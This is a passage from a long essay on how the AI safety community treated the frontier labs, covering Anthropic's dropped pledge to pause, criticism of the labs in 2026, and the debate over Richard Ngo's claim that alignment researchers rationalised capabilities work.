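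These were specific claims from people with inside knowledge, and some came with documents. They persuaded people whom years of argument on LessWrong had not, including Jacob Hilton. Leike and several others who left OpenAI joined Anthropic. Many people in the community who lost trust in one lab saw that as a reason to trust another more, as OpenAI's founders had when they distrusted DeepMind.

### What seventeen experts thought

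*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports the results of 17 interviews with AI safety experts. It was published in May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI's exit agreements were in the news, but McLean did the interviews between March 2023 and February 2024, so the answers were not reactions to that scandal. He asked everyone roughly the same questions, about when human-level AI would arrive, how it might cause a catastrophe, what would help, and whether the safety community had made any big mistakes.

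Five of the 17 interviewees thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Three complained that the community was too cosy with these companies. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something had gone wrong. Adam Gleave, who ran the research organisation FAR AI, said the community's overall record was "quite possibly" harmful. He wanted more experts independent of the companies, and thought people should not be scared to criticise the companies.

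The figures of three and five out of 17 are minimums, because McLean asked an open question about mistakes and counted the people who brought up each theme. The other 14 or 12 did not necessarily disagree. Nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, which removed some of the labs' harshest critics from the sample. But McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion and partly because he could easily reach them, so the proportions are not a reliable estimate for the whole field.

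The labs were also far from the most common complaint. Nine interviewees thought the community had relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Four said its members did not think enough for themselves. One of the four, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many people were deferring to others without realising it. People who defer to a few leaders may never form doubts about the labs, which is a different problem from having doubts and hiding them.

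Even the critics were unsure what to do. Filan saw a balance to strike between an "inside game", in which people join companies to make them more careful, and an "outside game" of pressure and protest. He observed that environmentalists had mostly played the outside game with oil companies, while the AI safety community had mostly played the inside game, and he found it hard to say which worked better. Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT had made governments pay attention.

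### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic is the hardest case for any theory about the community's silence. It employed many of the community's members, did much safety research, and warned about AI's dangers more openly than its rivals, so people who trusted it had real evidence for doing so.

Early doubters got a cool reception. One commenter replied to an anonymous post, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, that people at Anthropic were probably already thinking about such things, so an anonymous post wasn't needed. Another disliked the post but wanted someone to write a more detailed one, because many newcomers to AI safety felt positive about Anthropic by default. The author eventually deleted most of the original post.

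In March 2023, Anthropic said publicly that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and was releasing it only now that the best public models had nearly caught up. Some people had heard something stronger in private. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, wrote in a comment he later removed that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern came away from a conversation with Dario Amodei in October 2022 with the impression that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only the second-best and wait for somebody else to go first. Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, reported in 2025 that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had believed the same.

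In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said was ahead of every other model. Some employees told a LessWrong user that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to holding back, and that doing so had been more of a strategic priority at the time. The user listed six possible explanations. Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into what Amodei told them. Amodei might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, chosen words that would reassure an investor without binding him, lied, or deceived himself.

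The user then argued that even bad communication is serious in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology, and that if any of the five explanations involving Amodei is right, listeners should be more sceptical the next time he reassures them. As in many such disputes, they can decide how much to rely on his assurances without deciding whether he is a good person.

The three people who had the same impression could all have misunderstood Amodei, because they were not a random sample. If a fifth of listeners misunderstood an ambiguous statement, the chance that three random listeners would all misunderstand it is 0.8% (0.2^3). But if Amodei had similar conversations with 50 people, about ten would have misunderstood him, and those ten would be the most likely to complain when Claude 3 came out. The evidence isn't enough to determine what he said. If Anthropic had put its policy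 in writing, or the investors had asked it to, everyone would have known what the policy was and when it changed.

In 2025, a critic posted *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* on the EA Forum, echoing the OpenAI board's words about Altman. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* that she was not an expert on effective altruism and thought the term was a bit outdated. The critic pointed out that she was married to Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. The evasion was small compared with what critics had accused OpenAI of, but it involved the same people who had vouched for the company.

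### "Moderate accelerationists"

Remmelt Ellen, who had objected to lab listings on the 80,000 Hours job board, published the broadest case against Anthropic in 2025. Ellen argued that the company's leading researchers had acted as "moderate accelerationists", people who speed up AI development while believing they are making it safer. Ellen warned that the essay was not balanced, reasoning that Anthropic's staff already made the company's case well and somebody needed to make the opposite one.

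Much of the argument concerned what Anthropic's founders had done at OpenAI. Drawing on Hao's book, Ellen described how Dario Amodei had pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. Amodei reasoned that OpenAI should get far ahead and then take its time over safety before releasing anything. In January 2020, he and several future co-founders of Anthropic published the scaling laws, which showed competitors how to get better models by spending more. OpenAI then sold access to GPT-3, and the lead that Amodei had hoped to use for safety work set off a race instead.

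Ellen disputed the claim that all this was inevitable. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, had failed to persuade his company to pool its computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened its executives. A Chinese researcher had told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for something so speculative. Ellen guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Ellen also criticised Anthropic for competing on capabilities, lobbying to weaken a Californian safety bill, working with the US military, and campaigning mostly about risks it could address with little sacrifice.

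An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 answered that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong, and that it was too one-sided and uncharitable to deserve a long reply. The employee had written a list, before joining or as issues arose, of things Anthropic must not do, including severely or wilfully violating its scaling policy and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee said they would have quit and spoken out years earlier if Ellen's account were accurate. Others asked how much power the trust had in practice. One critic accepted that it had formal control over board appointments, but suspected that Anthropic's executives had at least as much influence over whom it chose.

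Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in Anthropic's first funding round, also replied. His policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, and he argued that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. He admitted that the investment might have signalled approval, which had made him hesitate at the time, and that well-known investors from the safety community might have helped the company recruit. Wei Dai had turned down a chance to invest for that reason, and because he did not want a financial interest to bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

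Another defender thought Ellen's side cared far too much about delay, because if people who worry about AI refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is that less worried people do the work, and the field slows only slightly. More facts about Anthropic would not resolve this disagreement, which depends largely on how much a year of delay is worth. Christiano guessed in 2022 that even a three-year speed-up would lower humanity's chance of survival by less than three percentage points. A more careful leading lab might make up for that. But Ellen thought nobody would ever be able to control such AI reliably, so no amount of care could compensate for lost time.

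That November, Samin's own post called Anthropic untrustworthy. Richard Ngo, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, raised a different objection to it. He agreed that Anthropic had done various shady things and that somebody should collect them in one place, but he found "untrustworthy" too vague. He wanted critics to name a standard and show that the company had fallen short of it, which would create common knowledge of particular misdeeds instead of a "miasma of distrust". He conceded that the community had historically made the opposite mistake of trusting too easily. A reader replied that Samin had listed explicit statements that Anthropic later contradicted, and that a debate about manners was distracting people from whether the company would keep its word.

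### The promise to pause

The clearest test of charity about the labs' motives came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in its original scaling policy. That policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", with stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not put the safeguards in place fast enough. Being charitable about Anthropic's motives would have meant believing a promise like this.

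Anthropic had already dropped smaller commitments. It had promised to define the next safety level before training models that needed the current one. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a journalist noticed that this promise was missing and that Anthropic had explained the change only in a marked-up PDF linked from its website.

Anthropic made the February change much more openly, announcing version 3.0 of the policy on its website and explaining its reasons (Anthropic, 2026). It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). The company also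 blamed a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the automatic pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had revised it three more times by the end of May.

Scott Alexander made the same argument in 2022, when he warned that slowing the careful labs would let careless ones take the lead. The argument may be correct, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and there was little regulation then either. A company that would pause only if its rivals did could have said so from the start, and people deciding whether to work there or invest in it would have known its position.

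Both sides of the 2023 argument could claim some support. The EA Forum essay about corporate power had predicted in 2024 that labs would discard responsible scaling policies once they became inconvenient, and Anthropic had now given up the central commitment in its own. Christiano had predicted that the policies would make regulation more likely. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such policies had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

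The change also doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. Its leaders may have meant the commitment and later found it too burdensome. The result is the same for someone who relied on it. On LessWrong, a reader asked the employee who had put their red lines in writing whether version 3.0 counted as a wilful violation of the policy. If it didn't, because Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the rules, the reader could not see what would. A promise to leave if the company violates its policy gives an employee little protection when the company can change that policy.

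### Autumn 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, by then Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Three years earlier, Leahy and Alfour had asked lab staff to state such estimates publicly.

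The journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei on television whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares, under his LessWrong name So8res (2026), writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Amodei also said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

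On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. In 2020, the most popular answers on LessWrong had recommended that such people consider joining OpenAI, and in 2021, the person who listed possible boycotts on the EA Forum had been careful not to advocate any of them. Bengio made his stronger request under his own name. As a famous professor, he needed neither a job at a lab nor a grant from the safety community's funders, and in theory someone in that position would be expected to speak out early.

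On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the MisAnthropic Statement. Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, although the company itself has warned that people could lose control of such AI or that it could give a few people too much power. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including from Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners.

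A signed public list is close to a textbook way of creating common knowledge, and a thousand names make it hard for a company to retaliate against any one signatory. But the list is weaker evidence of what the AI safety community thought. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026), the signatories included Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a leading accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. People who want AI to go faster have their own reasons to dislike a company that campaigns for regulation. Many other signatories had never belonged to the community, so they had no habit of interpreting the labs charitably to give up.

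People who spoke in both periods better show whether evidence or norms changed what was said. Hilton revised his opinion of OpenAI's leaders after he left and the company's secret agreements became public, which suggests that new evidence mattered most to him. Soares became blunter in 2023 without any new facts, and his argument in 2026 also relied mostly on what Anthropic's leaders had said in public. He said he did not know whether it was moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than one's rivals. But he argued that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to, and he thought Anthropic's leaders were not doing that.

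On the whole, new evidence seems to have done more than new norms to make criticism of the labs public. When Soares, Leahy and Alfour asked for frankness in 2023, the most visible result was an argument about the word "lie". Far more people turned against OpenAI after the resignations and leaked documents of 2024, and criticism of Anthropic became much broader after it withdrew its promise to pause. But new norms affected how quickly people could use the evidence. In 2020 Adam Shimi had to change the title of a question, whereas by 2026 a researcher who resigned in protest could expect others to ask what the company had done wrong.

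The labs responded to the pressure. When David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn and called its culture "broken", OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Altman and Hassabis. Investors continued to back Anthropic despite the criticism. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks, it went public the day after the MisAnthropic Statement and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering.

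On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the same essay, he called for laws that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training, though he still opposed a general pause. Holding back products costs a company money, so the decision is better evidence of sincerity than another statement of concern. The announcement came 12 days after the signatories' criticism, but Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since September, so the timing is weak evidence that they influenced him. The signatories had objected mainly to what Anthropic was building, which it could keep building while general releases were paused.

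## Richard Ngo's charge against the community and the replies

Richard Ngo blamed the AI safety community, while most people who spoke up in 2026 blamed the labs. In August, a month before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he published his second post titled *What just happened?*, subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization". He argued that over the past decade alignment researchers had done much of the work that made AI more powerful, and that their community had let them call it safety. He thought "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and "strong charitability/mistake theory norms" had together kept it from becoming common knowledge who was engaged in motivated reasoning and who was simply lying.

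Ngo had worked at two of the labs. He was a research engineer at DeepMind (Filan, 2022, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*), where he joined in 2018, worked on the AGI safety team, and left in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge. In 2021 he went to OpenAI to work on AI governance, and he admits that prestige was a large part of the reason. He told a reader not to give him much credit for leaving OpenAI, because the company had dissolved a colleague's team and he could have stayed only with much less freedom in his research.

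Ngo makes three independent claims. The first is that many researchers rationalised, finding safety reasons for work they wanted to do anyway. The second is that the rest of the community failed to say so. The third is that people stretched the term "alignment research" until it covered ordinary capabilities research. His complaint is that some people tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, which he calls pessimization. He thinks nobody should trust such people with great power, or trust a community that fails to hold them accountable. He does not claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world.

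### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Around 2018, alignment researchers had several proposals for scalable oversight, or supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Christiano proposed that many copies of a system that safely imitates people work together as a more capable system. Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AIs debate each other before a human judge. Filan (2021) describes Christiano as eventually running OpenAI's language model alignment team. Both men justified work on RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a first step towards such methods, but Ngo thinks the next step mostly never came.

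Instead, people who called themselves alignment researchers at all three leading labs helped make language models bigger and then added RLHF. OpenAI produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model in 2020 and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The Sparrow paper's title presented the chatbot as an improvement in alignment, and Demis Hassabis later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper proposed to "tackle alignment directly" by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo finds this absurd because there was no assistant to align until Anthropic built one.

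ChatGPT came out of similar work. OpenAI had developed WebGPT partly on the theory that a model that could look things up online would be more honest. By Ngo's account, this persuaded several safety-minded researchers, including Jacob Hilton, to work on it. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone on the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

This complicates the August 2022 argument about WebGPT, in which John Wentworth withdrew his accusation of lip service because of Christiano's account of how the team weighed the project's risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Under Ngo's post, a researcher who was at OpenAI at the time recalled telling everyone involved that greater honesty was a bad reason for the project. Both recollections could be accurate, since a team can hear an objection and reject it, but in 2022 Wentworth had heard only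 Christiano's.

It is harder to establish how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He stood by his reasons for doing that work between 2017 and 2020, and was not persuaded by the arguments that it had done harm. He thought ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good dialogues. One commenter could not see how anyone could think this after ChatGPT, which in the commenter's view differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have.

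Ngo sided with the commenter and cited a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. OpenAI's hired raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When he quoted this, Ngo added in brackets that the larger model had also learned from examples of good answers. This matters because Christiano had claimed that examples alone would have worked nearly as well. If the larger model was ordinary GPT-3, the comparison does not test his claim.

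Beth Barnes of METR pointed out another problem, that OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same kind of raters who then judged it. Ngo first thought this made little difference, but later conceded it could greatly shrink the advantage. He still found it suspicious that Christiano, who had worked on InstructGPT, did not discuss the result in his retrospective, and that the original version did not mention ChatGPT.

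Another reply to Christiano argued that somebody else would have used RLHF. The commenter said that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, specialised in reinforcement learning and would obviously have used it or something equally good. That may be right about OpenAI, but Ngo observes that the other people most likely to build a chatbot were also at labs whose safety researchers were telling themselves that someone else would do it. The researchers at each lab could have been right that another lab would build one, and together they could still have caused the outcome they all treated as inevitable.

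Few people disputed that the term "alignment research" had lost its meaning. Christiano himself had written in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that people should reject a vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, thought there had never been a natural line between alignment and capabilities. He saw nothing wrong with starting from RLHF, because a researcher who skips the simple method cannot tell whether a complicated one adds anything. If debate between AIs seemed to work, for example, the benefit might come from the human ratings.

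Ngo worries about chains of justification in which one researcher works directly on the hard part of alignment, a second does something that should help the first, and a third builds bigger models for the second to study. In his simplified history, Christiano was the second researcher, working on RLHF, and Dario Amodei was the third, working on scaling. Each might have a good argument for their work, but if nobody checks whether it ever helps the first researcher, almost anything can count as alignment research.

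A commenter who had worked on the paper *Safetywashing* reported that about half the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with general capabilities. A lab could therefore improve its scores on those benchmarks just by building a more capable model, so a better score is poor evidence of progress in safety as such. The correlation does not show that research aimed at those benchmarks makes models more capable, which Ngo's history would require.

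### The overhang argument

Ngo's best evidence of rationalisation concerns the overhang argument, which holds that building AI sooner prevents a sudden jump later, when more computing power is lying unused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI trained with 100 units of computing power is dangerous and AI trained with 800 is uncontrollable. The world has 100 units available in 2026, and the supply doubles every year. Developers who always use the whole supply will build dangerous AI in 2026 and uncontrollable AI in 2029, so they have three years to study dangerous systems before they become uncontrollable. If developers hold back until 2029, they can go from weak AI to uncontrollable AI in one project. Uncontrollable AI arrives the same year, but nobody has had time to prepare.

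This depends on the supply growing at the same rate whatever developers do. If early successes attract money and the supply instead quadruples every year, developers get from 100 units to 800 in 18 months and arrive in 2027. Ngo thinks AI progress has redirected capital on an enormous scale. He cites figures that put AI investment at 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies above the whole world's investment in oil and gas production.

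He also noticed that people applied the argument to whichever part of AI development they wanted to speed up. Christiano wrote that avoiding RLHF "at best introduces an important overhang", because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. Others made similar arguments about algorithms and investment. In each case they assumed that something else would limit the pace later. Ngo called this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the assumed limit was always something that safety researchers had not yet found a reason to speed up.

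Several readers thought he had misunderstood the argument. One said it had always been about the pace of progress, not the date on which powerful AI arrives. According to this reader, everybody knew that capabilities research would bring the date forward, and the hope was that progress would then be slower at each level of capability, as in the example above. The reader conceded that impressive demonstrations might attract more investment in hardware, which could undo the benefit. Another thought hardware investment would have taken off whenever the race began, and would have grown faster if the race had begun later.

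Another dispute was about a software-only singularity, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without needing new chips. Ngo argued that if this is about to happen, as many safety researchers now believe, then work meant to use up spare hardware has brought it closer. The reader who defended the argument replied that even a software-only singularity would be slower with fewer chips to run on. But another person expected it to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware investment, which would mean people had tried to use up the overhang at almost the worst possible time. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's record, thought the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

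A bad forecast is not necessarily a rationalisation, but Sam Altman's use of the argument is stronger evidence of one. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help to relieve an overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build new chip factories, which would add to the overhang. Altman might have changed his mind or had other reasons to want chips, but concern about an overhang can hardly have been guiding his plans by then.

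Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, and was shocked that he had never seriously considered this possibility. He describes his earlier reaction as "flinching away" from it. He attributes this partly to Altman's manner, which he says gives off very strong signals of sincerity. On physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Ngo said that Altman has an "earnest mode" and a "Machiavellian mode", and is so good at both that people are sometimes shocked when he switches. But Altman's manner did not stop everyone from doubting him. The researcher who had objected to WebGPT reported saying "i told you so" at OpenAI when the company's investment in chips came to light.

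### Did the researchers fool themselves?

Showing that many other people rationalised is harder. Marks accepted that he was following the same policy as Christiano and Jan Leike, and that he should change it if they had made things worse. But he did not think Ngo had shown this, because *What just happened?* counted the harms of their work and treated the benefits as close to zero.

Marks listed three ways in which the situation is better than it could have been. Current models could do great damage but mostly refrain. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, so people can monitor it. They are also somewhat useful on tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating an incident and writing it up. Marks thought the decision to build AI from language models had probably contributed a lot to all three. He also thought any real progress in alignment would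 make AI products more attractive, so the fact that a technique helped sell chatbots does not show that it was bad for safety.

Ngo agreed that many things had gone much better than expected, but credited most of this to luck. Another reader doubted that the benefits were due to safety researchers, because companies have their own reasons to fix any problem that customers can see. If so, fixing such problems early mainly brings forward the next, more powerful model and leaves less time for problems that are harder to notice. The reply was that a problem obvious enough for a company to fix may still not be obvious enough to make the whole world stop, so finding it sooner could matter.

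A commenter whom Ngo calls Lukas raised the central difficulty, which was that the people Ngo accused had said other benefits could outweigh the harm of faster progress, not that it was harmless. Ngo therefore needed to show how large the harm was. Lukas saw two ways to prove that they were rationalising. Ngo could show either that any clear-eyed assessment would have found more harm than benefit, or that their arguments were so bad or changed so much over time that self-deception explained them better than an honest attempt to weigh things up.

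Ngo admitted that he could not do the first, because the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise and he did not trust anyone's estimates of that, including his own. He relied on the second, pointing out, for instance, that people at the labs defended language models as a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, then pioneered reinforcement learning on language models. That inconsistency is suggestive, but it is fully convincing only if the same people did both, and Ngo mostly describes groups. Lukas was not persuaded that Christiano's retrospective was a rationalisation.

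Another reader, Tom, made a more modest version of the charge. He thought it very unclear whether safety researchers had made the world worse overall. But many of them had promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and he found it plausible that they had done the reverse. He pointed out that if everyone had refused to do capabilities work, most of Anthropic's staff might have been working on alignment instead. The objection was that this compares the community with an ideal version of itself. Effective altruists who moved from animal welfare to AI safety, for example, did not make animals worse off than if there had been no effective altruists. A reader arguing on Ngo's side then agreed that alignment was probably no worse off than it would have been without the community.

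Others rejected the idea of pessimization altogether. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that most of Ngo's cases need no special explanation. In the discussion of his first post, called *What just happened?*, one commenter suggested that capabilities had been much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that anyone who drew attention to AGI would inspire some people to race towards it. If that fully explains what happened, the commenter saw no clear mistake, because there may have been no better option. Wei Dai blamed people's general weakness at strategy, and said that MIRI had for years planned to build a superintelligence with a small team. Ngo replied that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because it began with theory instead of large amounts of computing power.

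The reply that affected Ngo most was a reader's comment that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a harsh critic unlikely to make excuses for OpenAI, had very much liked the RLHF paper. Ngo called this surprising, and said it moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF had been "a reasonable bet at the time" that only looks bad in hindsight. Other readers corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a later paper, which used human feedback to train models to summarise text. He liked that its researchers had realised the method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. He was praising good scientific practice, not necessarily the plan to build products with RLHF. But his praise does show that some of this work met his standards, so Ngo was right to become less confident that its bad effects had been predictable.

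Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing alignment theory. A reader thought this was surprising if money and prestige had been guiding their reasoning. Ngo replied that the returns to working at a lab diminish after a few years, so their leaving was consistent with his view. That may be so, but if the theory that people were rationalising fits both their staying and their leaving, neither is evidence for it.

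Ngo deliberately relaxed the rationalist rule about motives to write the post. He explained in a footnote that the rule had worked out so badly that he would not treat people's own accounts of their motives as authoritative. He also wrote that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, though it was obviously useful to competitors. One reader replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo answered that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his roles as the team's leader and the paper's senior author. He suspected the source was being too kind to Amodei, but he retracted the accusation.

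A charitable reader would have been less likely to make that mistake, since an author's name on a paper is weak evidence of when that author wanted to release it. But Ngo had made a specific accusation in public, so people who knew more soon corrected the mistake, whereas a vague private suspicion of Amodei might have lasted for years.

### No credit for holding back

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thought Ngo had underestimated what he was asking of people. At a retreat in early 2023, the group discussed how to get more out of language models, for example by giving them somewhere to write down intermediate thoughts. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and went on with its theoretical work. Kulveit said the group got roughly no credit for this. It might have become richer and more famous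 if it had pursued the ideas, but it struggled to keep people and raise money until its funding improved in 2026.

Kulveit applied the same reasoning to Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo's post holds up as an example of integrity. People listen to Kokotajlo's warnings partly because he used to work at OpenAI. Someone with even more foresight would never have joined, and might never have been noticed. Kulveit added that this was partly true of Ngo too. Ngo agreed that his experience at the labs and the money he made there should make readers more sceptical of him and his advice.

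One reader thought Kulveit's complaint was "missing a mood". This reader could probably have earned ten times as much in a capabilities job but preferred not to die, and thought the choice would be easy for anyone who kept the danger in mind. Kulveit doubted that most people could keep it in mind. In his experience, their beliefs gradually change until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful, so they do not consciously decide to endanger everyone for money. He added that being intelligent only helps them find better justifications.

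Kulveit described the same self-deception as Ngo, but his account of its cause suggests a different remedy. If rewards distort beliefs, allowing people to accuse each other of motivated reasoning will not help much while the rewards stay the same. One reader suggested a way to reward restraint. Researchers could publish a cryptographic hash of a dangerous idea, a short code that reveals nothing by itself but later proves they had written the idea down. Another reader had considered doing this and found that proving an idea was any good took too much work.

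Ngo replied that he was mainly trying to reach a small number of potential leaders who could resist such pressures and make resistance easier for others. He believed groups that rewarded restraint would achieve more in the long run. But he acknowledged, as one piece of evidence for Kulveit's view, that Benjamin Ross Hoffman had spent years making much the same points as Ngo and the wider community had hardly noticed him.

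In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo regretted accepting an offer from an organisation called Resolution without first thinking much more carefully about how joining might be bad. He said that he often wrote about how incentives distort people's thinking but had still failed to allow for this in his own case.

### Whether the norms caused the silence

Ngo gives less evidence for his claim about the community's silence than for his other two claims, and promises more in later posts. He refers readers to the comments under Hoffman's 2017 post and Adam Shimi's 2020 question about OpenAI, and says there were very few other discussions before ChatGPT. He does not mention the two public arguments about OpenAI in autumn 2021. He also says he could find no critical statement by Christiano from his time at OpenAI, but Christiano had conceded in the comments on Hoffman's blog that the lab was not investing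 much in alignment.

Ngo's most striking evidence is that he had strongly downvoted Shimi's question himself, which he discovered when he looked at it again while writing *What just happened?*. A strong downvote counts for more than an ordinary one. He thinks he did it because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI, and he was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was".

The vote was recorded at the time, but he described his motive from memory six years later. If he remembers correctly, he was afraid of damaging a relationship that the community needed. He did not yet work at OpenAI, though he joined the following year and may already have hoped to. He does not say that he thought Shimi was being unfair to the lab. So the downvote shows that at least one reader tried to bury a question out of fear, which supports half of Ngo's explanation, but it provides no evidence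 about charity.

His reaction to Altman is better evidence about charity. The norm recommends taking people's claims at face value, and Ngo says he avoided even considering that he should stop. But he blames sycophancy, by which he means a tendency to avoid criticising, contradicting or feeling cynical about the powerful. People in companies with no tradition of steelmanning also avoid thinking badly of their bosses, so the norm may only have made it easier for Ngo to mistake deference for fairness.

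Christiano's relative silence about his employer has an even more ordinary explanation. Ngo grants that it is very normal not to criticise one's company in public, and says that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better. He thinks the problem is that outsiders who did not know how normal this was took the researchers' silence as a reason to trust the company. Outsiders could make that mistake without any norm of charity, just by misjudging how freely an employee can speak.

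Marks summarised part of Ngo's argument as a request that he publicly dissociate himself from the label "AI safety", because companies use the label to recruit people for capabilities work. He declined. He thinks people are too easily drawn into disputes between factions, and he had decided some time ago to write publicly about factual questions on which he has expertise, without denouncing one group or cheering for another. He wants readers to be able to take his words at their plain meaning. Ngo replied that he cared less about labels than about whether people used kinds of reasoning that power could easily corrupt.

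Marks's policy makes his own statements more trustworthy. But if everyone with inside knowledge adopted it, none of them would ever tell the public that a particular leader was untrustworthy. The policy is the closest thing in the replies to a norm that directly produces silence, but it is not quite the norm Ngo blamed, since someone can refuse to denounce people in public while thinking very badly of them.

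Ngo's third claim suggests that people could also fail to speak out because they have no agreed standard to appeal to, however willing they are to discuss motives. If "alignment research" can mean almost anything, it is hard to accuse someone of abandoning it. Marks had compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate in the hope of sparing civilians, knowing that this also makes the army more effective. Ngo developed the comparison into a story about a movement that tries to prevent the First World War. Several of its leaders take jobs designing more precise weapons, which are so good that they attract heavy investment. After that, the movement can no longer tell members who are trying to prevent war from those who are rationalising or lying.

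Other readers proposed simpler explanations. One thought that many people in AI safety were more excited by AI than repelled by it, because LessWrong had grown out of a movement that hoped superintelligence would cure death. These people might stay on good terms with the labs because they wanted what the labs were building. Another reader suggested that competitive fields promote people who seek power. In that case, most researchers could be sincere even if many of the most influential ones were not.

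*Did the alignment community underestimate its power* questions whether speaking out would have achieved much. Of the internal battles at OpenAI that it lists, it counts only two as victories for the safety side: Musk's departure and the fight over the attempt to turn the company into an ordinary for-profit. The more recent victory, over the for-profit attempt, took outside pressure from former employees, Nobel laureates and two state attorneys general. But outsiders can help only if they know that something is wrong, so this gives insiders more reason to speak publicly.

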